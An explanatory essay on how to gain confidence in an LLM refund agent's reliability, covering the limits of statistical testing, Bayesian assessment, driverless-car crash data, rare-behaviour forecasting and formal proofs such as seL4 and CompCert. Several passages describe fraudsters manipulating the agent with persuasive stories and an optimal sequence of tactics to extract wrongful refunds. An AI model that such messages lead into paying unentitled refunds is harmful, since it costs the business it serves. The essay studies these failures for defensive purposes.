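The test requests also have to resemble the ones the agent will receive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Suppose all 3,000 test requests are in English, but 3% of live requests are in Dutch, and the agent wrongly pays one in ten of those. The shop would pay 30 wrongful refunds a day even though the agent had passed every test. More English tests would tighten the bound on the error rate for English requests but would not reduce the wrongful refunds on Dutch ones.

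The system also has to stay the same. Strictly, the count goes back to zero whenever the programmers edit the prompt or the hosting company updates the LLM, and few development teams could keep both fixed for the 300 days that the one-in-a-million claim requires. Littlewood and Strigini argue against keeping the old count even when the change is a repair, because an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards.

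The calculation for the 80% grader also assumed, generously, that the grader misses failures at random. A second LLM that grades the agent may believe the same well-written lie about a damaged parcel that the agent believed. If so, it catches 0% of the bad refunds of that kind, however many tests the shop runs. El Filali and Bedar note that evaluations by an LLM inherit that LLM's biases and failure modes. *A Calibrated Instrument* also summarises 2026 work by Feng and colleagues, who found a way to calibrate an AI judge that makes mistakes, so that testers can still use its grades to show that failures are rarer than a set limit. To calibrate its grader, the shop would have people regrade a sample of answers, including some that the LLM had passed. A grader can also raise false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would flag about 30 in 3,000 tests, which is ten times the number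 of true failures expected from an agent at the owner's limit.

Finally, the bound holds only while nobody is searching for failures. A fraudster who finds one wording that works will keep using it, however rare it was among ordinary requests.

Careful staff could meet these conditions reasonably well for the shop's limit of 1 in 1,000. They would need to test a few thousand different requests, check their grader, and test again after changes. The conditions are much harder to meet when the tolerable failure rate is thousands of times lower.

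### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aircraft engineers met this problem long before LLMs. The most quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They add that the system it applies to is likely to be one of many on board.

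In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated at NASA how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system with that failure rate fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

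As programmers fix bugs, the remaining ones take longer to find, because the bugs that show up most often are found first. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold.

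Another approach is to combine two unreliable systems, but this probably prevents fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves 1 request in 1,000, and so does a second LLM that checks its work. If they fail independently, both will be wrong on only one request in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish such independence by experiment at very low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that it is unlikely in the first place because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of requests are hard, and each LLM wrongly approves a tenth of those and never errs on the rest. Each still has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, but even if their errors on the hard requests are independent of each other, both are wrong on 1 request in 10,000. That is a hundred times more often than if they failed independently across all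 requests.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Such systems may be testable even to very high standards. In their example, testing software that handles one input a day, at a tenth of a second per test, would take about 1.3 years. The shop can run many copies of its agent at once, so it could probably run 3 million test requests in much less than 300 days. It would still have to find 3 million realistic requests and know the right answer to each. Butler and Finelli made the same point about conventional software, where deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

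Littlewood and Strigini put the limit in a form that is easier to remember. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer needs a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. For the shop, 3,000 requests without a wrongful refund give even odds that the agent handles the next 3,000, about seven hours of traffic, without one. The chance of a whole day without one is only 23%. That's tolerable for wrongful refunds of €80, but not for any failure whose limit in the shop's table was "none".

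So the advocates of proof are right that testing alone can't support the confidence some uses demand, at least where the tolerable failure rate is near one in a billion. That doesn't mean proof can support it, and the aviation authorities of the time relied on neither. They set no numerical target for software errors in their guidance, because no available method could show that a program had met one, and asked for good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini report that the guidelines of Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, never allowed safety-critical software an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands, so designers had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms.

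### Adding what the shop already knows

The even-odds rule is for an observer with no prior opinion, but most real observers have one. The shop may have run a similar agent for a year, or may know that the programmers' last five projects went well. Bayesian statistics can use such knowledge. The assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it on the test results. But nobody knows enough to specify a complete prior, and whoever wants the software released can choose one that makes it look reliable.

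In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, rather than a full prior. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes this worst-case prior as the most conservative set of beliefs that fits what the assessor knows. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) adds that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

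Suppose last year's record makes the owner 80% sure that the agent wrongly pays at most 1 request in 10,000, and the owner has no view beyond that. The worst case puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 20% just above the limit of 1 in 1,000, because an agent that only slightly exceeds the limit is the hardest to catch. After n clean tests, the probability that the agent is within the limit is then at least

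0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.999ⁿ)

Given the owner's starting belief, the probability that the claim is true reaches 95% after about 1,730 tests with no failures and 98% after 3,000. The 3/n bound does not give this probability.

If the owner wants to claim a rate below one in a million, and starts out 80% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million, 3,000 clean tests raise the guaranteed probability that the claim is true only from 80% to 80.04%. Littlewood and Strigini found the same in their own example, where an assessor who wanted a typical failure-free run of a million hours, but would test for only a thousand, essentially had to believe in the million hours before testing began.

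A good track record is weak justification for believing that software has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, one calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed in the next. Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which is far too low to support the one-in-a-billion claim. A formally proved check in payment code could justify a much stronger belief, but only about the one failure it prevents.

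*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor reasons conservatively and doubts that the tests are independent, a growing record of successes eventually lowers confidence in the software under some weak prior beliefs. A simplified case with two possibilities shows how this could happen. If the agent fails on 1 request in 10,000 and the tests are independent, it has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. If it fails on 1 request in 500, but the tests are so alike that passing one means passing them all, it has a 99.8% chance of a clean record of any length. A very long clean record is therefore evidence for the second possibility, in which the agent is less reliable. In practice, an assessor who sees 100,000 passes and no failures should ask whether the tests differ enough.

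### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of this kind. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their safety, and hundreds of billions for some claims. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock considered it impossible to show before release, by test-driving alone, how often the cars would injure or kill people.

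*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's figure that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It still publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers that mileage too small for a statistically significant result. RAND's figure of 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

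Less severe crashes are more common, so the evidence on them builds up sooner. Waymo compares its own crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

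There were about 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even the cautious calculation above, which allows for chance, rules out a rate above about 0.03 per million miles. A gap this large is hard to explain by chance, so any doubts have to be about whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas many human drivers don't report their crashes to the police. The company therefore raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, but makes no such correction for the other two rows. It leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven little. It weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but can't adjust for the time of day. It also pools all its software versions, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each, so the figures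 describe several years of Waymo's driving rather than the version on the road today.

Waymo has an interest in the result, so an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the researchers read 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, counting "maybe" as yes. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The method differed from Waymo's and relied on subjective judgements, but both results agree in direction. The mileage figures still came from the company, because no American rule requires operators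 to publish them.

The study's strong overall result also weakens quickly when researchers divide it by city. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and the true rate there could plausibly have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The cars had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 on average over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

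Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make the cars "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were also empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The result also doesn't carry over to other companies. Cruise, a competitor, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. That year, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

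Kalra and Paddock were right that nobody could collect such a record before release. Waymo collected it afterwards by expanding in stages, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024, exposing the public to the risk in the meantime. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release a new version, and uses the crash statistics only afterwards, to check that the decision was sound. The shop's canary release follows the same plan on a smaller scale.

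### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Counting failures discards information, because a request that the agent handled correctly in every test may still have come close to failing. Some recent research measures how close by estimating the probability that each request produces a bad output. Running the same request repeatedly helps with this estimate, although it adds no new cases to a count.

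Suppose the shop does this for its 5,000 old requests and finds that 1 request in 10 has more than a 0.01% chance of leading to a wrongful refund, 1 in 100 has more than a 0.1% chance, and 1 in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance. On logarithmic scales, these points lie on a straight line. If the line continues, 1 request in 10,000 has more than a 10% chance. The test set probably contains no such request, but the live agent would receive about one a day. *Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records, gives conditions under which extending the line is reasonable.

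*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested forecasts of this kind for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the evaluation. The shop would need the same thousandfold increase, from 3,000 tests to 3 million, to support the one-in-a-million claim. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests, too many to test in advance, but they tested it only at sizes where they could check the forecasts.

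*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecast the chance that at least one request in a deployment would exceed a given level of risk. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions, 7,725 in all. The researchers estimated the risks on a random 30% (the evaluation set) and reliably predicted the worst case among the other 70% (the deployment set). This was a fairly easy test, because the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set and a random split would put some version of nearly every question in both.

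A forecast is also a weaker claim than the 3/n bound. The bound requires no assumption about how risk varies between requests, whereas the forecast depends on the line staying straight where there are no data. The forecast can cover a more extreme version of a weakness that the tests have already touched, but not the Dutch requests if the test set was in English, because the line was fitted without them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its forecasts need test requests that represent future use, and suggests updating them as live data come in. The shop could do this with little effort during its canary release by writing down how many high-risk requests it expects among the first few thousand and comparing that number with how many arrive.

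## What a formal guarantee says and what proofs have delivered

The owner asked that the refund agent never pay more than €200 without approval. Tests cannot show this, however many the agent passes. A proof can, but only within a mathematical description of the shop that somebody has to write first. The proof's value therefore depends on how well that description matches the real shop and on exactly what the programmers proved.

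### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build a formal guarantee from three parts. The *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model and produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

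Without a world model, a proof can only relate a program's outputs to its inputs. The shop could prove, for example, that its payment function never sends an instruction for €250 unless an approval came with the request. But the owner cares about the money that leaves the bank account, so the world model has to include what the payment provider does with an instruction. What else it has to include depends on the task. For an LLM that translates programs between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues would describe only the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For a self-driving car, they would add other road users, the weather and the physical space around the car.

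Under their definition, a valid proof is not enough. The specification should also reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, and the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Nobody has to understand the AI model, as long as the verifier shows that the model's outputs meet the specification.

### The refund cap as a formula

The shop's world model might rest on four assumptions:

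- The LLM may output any text at any moment.
- Every refund goes through the payment function.
- The payment provider carries out each instruction once, in euros, for the stated amount.
- Only an employee can create an approval.

Call a complete history of messages, approvals and payments a *run*, and let R be the set of all runs that these assumptions and the code of the payment function allow. The refund cap is then

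for every run r in R and every payment p in r: amount(p) > 200 → approved(p)

The arrow means "implies". A payment of €200 or less always satisfies the formula, and a larger one satisfies it only if an employee approved it.

A proof would establish that no run in R contains an unapproved refund above €200. R contains infinitely many runs, including ones in which a fraudster controls every word the LLM writes. The proof would remain valid when the hosting company replaces the LLM, because the first assumption is true of any LLM.

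The formula leaves out whether the customer was entitled to the money, and whether the employee who approved a €900 refund looked at the photo first. It also has a gap that the owner may not have intended. The agent could pay €200 five times for one broken television, and each of the five payments would satisfy the formula. A better version limits the total:

for every run r in R and every order o: the unapproved refunds for o in r add up to at most 200

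A valid proof of the first version would not reveal the gap. Somebody has to read the formula and think of the television.

### Guarantees that allow some risk

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe AI" allows for some risk, despite its name. Their definition covers yes-or-no proofs, like the one for the refund cap, and proved limits on the probability of a violation. It also covers estimates of such a limit, provided that the estimates converge as the verifier gets more computing power. They suggest using an estimate mainly when nobody can find a proof or define the unwanted behaviour formally.

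A proved limit on the chance of failure can still be uncomfortably high. Suppose each refund above €200 needs approval through a new random six-digit code, and the payment function allows three attempts per request. An LLM that can output anything can guess codes, and its three guesses have a 3 in a million chance of including the right one. With 10,000 requests a day, the chance of at least one unapproved large refund is at most 3% a day. This limit meets the definition of a formal guarantee, but it allows an average of nearly one such refund a month. Twelve-digit codes lower the limit to 3 in 100 million a day, though the owner still has to decide what limit is low enough.

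A proof that an estimate converges is a weaker guarantee. It shows that the estimate will get as close as anyone likes to the right value with enough computing time, but not how far off it will be after an hour or a week.

Even a yes-or-no proof leaves some risk, because the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues bound this risk. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the owner thinks that on any day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the four assumptions fails, perhaps because a new employee connects another program to the payment provider. The chance of a whole year without an unapproved refund above €200 is then at least 0.999³⁶⁵, about 69%. The true figure may be much higher, since a failed assumption needn't lead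 to a bad refund. But the proof doesn't supply ε, and critics doubt that anyone can make it small enough for dangerous uses.

### Eleven levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing and formal proof on the same scale:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can compare systems |
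| 3 | Fills test templates at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Generates new tests in response to the system's answers, to try to fool it |
| 5 | Does the same, but also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Does the same, but can search first where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a limited time |
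| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee. The shop's test on 5,000 old requests is at level 2. At level 9, the true probability can't exceed the proved limit, as long as the world model is right. The bound calculated from 3,000 clean tests doesn't reach level 9, because the method may give too low a bound one time in twenty.

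The levels rank how strong the argument is, not how safe the system is. For example, the 3% limit for six-digit codes is at level 9. A payment function with twelve-digit codes and no proof would be safer, though its owner would have less reason to believe so.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models, specifications and verifiers on separate scales, so a high level for the verifier is little evidence about the other two. The refund cap would be at level 3 on the specification scale, where people write limited properties by hand. A specification at level 7, the top of that scale, would encode everything humans might want in every context.

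### Correct without being precise

A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Suppose the shop starts selling to American customers and refunds them in dollars. The cap is still €200, and over the past year a dollar has been worth between €0.84 and €0.88.

A programmer writes a world model in which a dollar is worth €0.86. In that model a refund of $232 costs €199.52, so a payment function that allows it provably stays within the cap. When the dollar is actually worth €0.88, the same refund costs €204.16, which exceeds the cap.

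Another programmer assumes only that a dollar is worth between €0.50 and €1.00. This range is too wide to predict what a refund will cost, but it easily covers every rate of the past year, whereas an exact rate would be wrong on most days. Under this assumption, the largest refund that provably stays within the cap is $200. It will usually cost about €172, and it can't cost more than €200 at any rate in the range.

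The wide range is a *sound overapproximation*, a description that includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Anything the description excludes therefore never happens in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to be sound overapproximations wherever feasible.

This caution means the shop has to refer a $220 refund to an employee, although the refund would probably cost only €189. An overapproximation can also be too wide to prove anything useful. Assuming that the LLM may output any text works well for the cap, because the payment function can check the amount itself. The same assumption is useless for entitlement, because it allows for an LLM that finds every customer entitled.

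Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The world model defines a set of possible behaviours rather than predicting what a person will do, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. It is much easier to describe a fraudster who may type anything than one with realistic habits.

Soundness still depends on facts about the world. If the dollar rose to €1.05, a $200 refund would cost €210, regardless of what the programmers had proved. Where nobody can write a suitable description by hand, software might learn one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to methods that learn a description and measure its error.

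### seL4, a proved operating-system kernel

Engineers have proved programs correct that are far larger than a payment function. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system *kernel*, which has unrestricted access to the hardware, so an error in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report a kernel of 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler, with a computer-checked proof of 200,000 lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. On the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, the proof would reach no higher than level 9, because hardly anybody could read it all.

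The proof establishes that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. Klein and colleagues proved this in two steps. The programmers wrote a detailed prototype in Haskell, which a tool could translate into the logic of the proof, and the team proved that the prototype does only what the specification allows. They then proved that the C code does only what the prototype allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and no malformed request from another program can subvert it.

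In 2009 the proof assumed that the *compiler* (the program that translates C into machine code), the assembler code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware all worked correctly. Klein and colleagues wrote that "verification can never be absolute". In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later added a proof that the kernel's machine code correctly implements the C program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 project's current account, *Verification*, also lists proofs that the kernel doesn't leak information.

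Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar second kernel to take about 8 person-years including the proof, twice their estimate for ordinary development. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a 100-line payment function would take a specialist six or seven weeks. This estimate is probably too high, because the refund cap is a far simpler property than full correctness and the parts of a payment function affect each other less than those of a kernel.

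Changes can also take a lot of work. Adding one self-contained function to the kernel took a day of programming and less than a week of proof work. Another change touched less than 5% of the code but affected so many proved properties that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

The proof work found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 already found through student projects and an adaptation to another processor. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the design or places that programmers had forgotten to update, but many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. Comparing the two counts overstates the advantage of proof, because the code was new and only a few people had used it. A severe test of the kind Hoare recommended would surely have caught some of the 144.

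The first step of the proof led to about 500 changes in the specifications, and about half of them concerned errors in the algorithms or the design. Trying to prove something about a specification is evidently a good way to find its errors, though it doesn't find all of them. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has precisely the bugs of its specification. They answer that the specification is easier for people to check because it uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation. The seL4 project also still runs tests, partly on code that is assumed correct in the proof.

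### A verified compiler under random testing

The first seL4 proof relied on the compiler being correct, which was a real risk. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

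One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Yang and colleagues found six mistranslations in its front end, which reads the C code and which the proof did not fully cover. In one case the translated program got a comparison between −1 and 1 wrong. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the size limit on a number in a certain instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, and the next program in the chain rejected them. CompCert also crashed in a handful of cases.

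Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's *middle end*, the part that makes programs faster, although other compilers do badly there. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, 49 were in the middle end. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end code. The researchers then tested the newer version for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslations.

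That last result is operational evidence in support of a proof, and it has the usual limits. For example, Csmith didn't generate programs with text strings or decimal arithmetic, so the six years of testing don't show how CompCert handles those.

### Where three verified distributed systems failed

A *distributed system* runs on several computers, which may have to agree on the same data even when one crashes or a message gets lost. The rules for reaching agreement, called the protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved both such protocols and the code implementing them correct. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing.

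| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | A similar bug in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi took a line break inside a request for the start of a new command | A line break in a customer's message adds a second refund instruction |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the proof program had crashed | The release script doesn't notice that the proof never ran |
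| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice | The formula allows a second payment when a request arrives twice |

To show the gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer ignored repeated requests. The verifier still accepted it. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they set out to prove didn't cover repeated requests. The refund cap has a similar omission. If a connection drops and the shop's software sends an €80 refund again, the customer may get €160. Both versions of the formula permit this because €160 is below the cap.

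One of the crashes happened inside code that a tool had generated from proved code. After one of Verdi's computers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another computer ran out of memory while listing the missing requests. The proof covered the list the function would return but not the memory needed to build it.

The build tool's bug was more alarming because it could make a proof worthless without anyone noticing. IronFleet's package included incompatible files that stopped the proof program from running, and the build tool then passed any program, even one that asserted something false. A simple precaution is to check that the verifier rejects a program that should fail.

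None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol errors and spent more than eight months on the search. They found no bugs in the network and disk connections of IronFleet, which had the least unproved code. They studied only three research prototypes and concentrated on the servers.

A valid proof rules out the errors it covers, so it is partly a matter of logic that the errors lay elsewhere. But the proof tools could have accepted faulty arguments, or the unproved parts could have been too large to check. In these systems, the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools where the bugs were found typically came to a few hundred lines. That is small enough to test thoroughly, and a test suite that Fonseca and colleagues built for the purpose detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The shop could similarly test the code that turns the LLM's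 text into a payment instruction and the code that sends the instruction to the provider.

It is less clear how much the proofs improved reliability overall. Fonseca and colleagues also read 555 bug reports from four unproved systems in wide use and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems have many more features and users. In a mailing-list post about the study, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers checked by other methods. Jones also asks which method gives the most reliable software for the same resources, which counting bugs in three prototypes can't show.

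The 12 protocol bugs were also only about 2% of the reports. Most of the others concerned data storage (230) and management tools (160). So CompCert's proof covered a part where other compilers have many of their bugs, while the proofs of distributed systems covered a part that is hard to get right but accounts for few of the reported errors. The refund agent is closer to the distributed systems, because a proof of the cap would rule out one rare and expensive failure, but the shop would still make up to ten wrongful refunds a day.

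## Whether proofs about the AI model itself are possible

Programmers wrote the rules of the kernel, the compiler and the distributed systems line by line before anyone proved anything about them, but nobody wrote the rules that the refund agent's LLM follows. Most of the shop's wrongful refunds would come from that LLM. Engineers often argue that such software can't be proved correct because the same request can get two different replies. Knowing why the replies differ helps to test that argument.

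### Why the same request gets different replies

An LLM generates text one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a customer complains about a broken vase, and the LLM assigns 70% to a token that begins an approval and 30% to one that begins a refusal. The agent would refuse about three of every ten identical complaints. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance matters. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the agent should approve every time.

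In practice the replies still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it rounds as it adds. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The order of the additions therefore affects the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the company's researchers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

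According to Thinking Machines, the main reason an agent can reply differently to the same request is that a server processes several customers' requests together, in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. Batches are larger when the server is busy, so the reply to one customer can depend on how many others are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had blamed graphics chips, which run thousands of calculations at once and might add the results in whatever order they finish. But a chip that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same answer each time.

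To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an openly available LLM, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and small differences like this one led to the 80 different answers.

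The researchers then rewrote the routines to add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a common routine divides a list of 1,000 items into however many equal parts will keep the chip busy, perhaps four parts of 250. The new routine always cuts pieces of 256, which leaves a last piece of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller LLM, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

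If the shop paid for that extra computing time, its programmers could replay a disputed refund and see exactly what the agent did. This would bring them no closer to a proof, because an agent that always gives the same reply to the same request may always give the same wrong reply. Adding even a comma also makes it a different request, which may get a different reply.

Replies can also change for reasons other than chance or rounding. When the hosting company silently replaces the LLM, a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. The shop could prevent this by running an open LLM on its own machines, although a new chip or software version might still change the rounding. The agent's surroundings change too. If a parcel's status in the order database changes from "on its way" to "delivered", the same complaint should then get a different reply.

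### Proofs that allow for chance

A program that rolls a die and adds 10 never shows more than 16. A proof of this covers all six outcomes, so nobody needs to predict the roll. The proof of the refund cap likewise covers any text the LLM produces, even if sampling, rounding or a new version changes it.

When the chance of an outcome matters, engineers can use *probabilistic model checking*. They describe a system as a set of states, with probabilities for moving between them, and a tool such as PRISM calculates the probability of ever reaching a bad state. If some moves have no known probability because they depend on somebody's choice, the tool looks for the choices that make the bad state most likely.

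Suppose a customer with no right to a refund can ask the shop's agent up to three times. Each time, the customer either asks plainly or invents a sad story. The agent wrongly pays 1% of plain requests and 3% of stories. It passes 10% of refused plain requests and 80% of refused stories to an employee, who always turns the customer down for good.

On the last attempt, the story is the better tactic, with a 3% chance of success. With two attempts left, starting with the story gives 3% + 0.97 × 0.2 × 3%, or about 3.6%. Starting with a plain request gives 1% + 0.99 × 0.9 × 3%, or about 3.7%, because the customer more often gets a second try. By the same calculation, the best sequence of these tactics for three attempts is two plain requests followed by the story, which gives 4.3%. A tester who assumed that fraudsters always use the most persuasive message would have tried three stories and estimated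 the chance at 3.7%.

In this example, the agent's replies have probabilities but the customer's tactics don't. People who work in formal methods usually reserve the word "non-determinism" for uncertainty without probabilities. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann wants world models to include both kinds of uncertainty, so that a proof can hold without anyone guessing how likely each tactic is.

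So non-determinism doesn't prevent proof. But the calculation assumed the agent's error rates were 1% and 3%, and the shop could only have got those rates from tests. The 4.3% is a proved limit only if they are right. The shop could allow for sampling error by using the highest plausible rates, but the result would still depend on operational evidence. To prove an error rate without tests, someone would have to reason about the LLM's weights.

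### The appeal to undecidability

Some critics argue that theory rules out proofs about the AI model itself. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop (the *halting problem*). In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs share or none has. Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* and concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI far more capable than people.

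Their argument shows that a safety checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose the shop had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it would ever pay an unapproved refund above €200. A programmer could take any program P that makes no payments and write a new program that runs P and then refunds €500 without approval. The new program pays the refund only if P stops, so the checker would also determine whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P.

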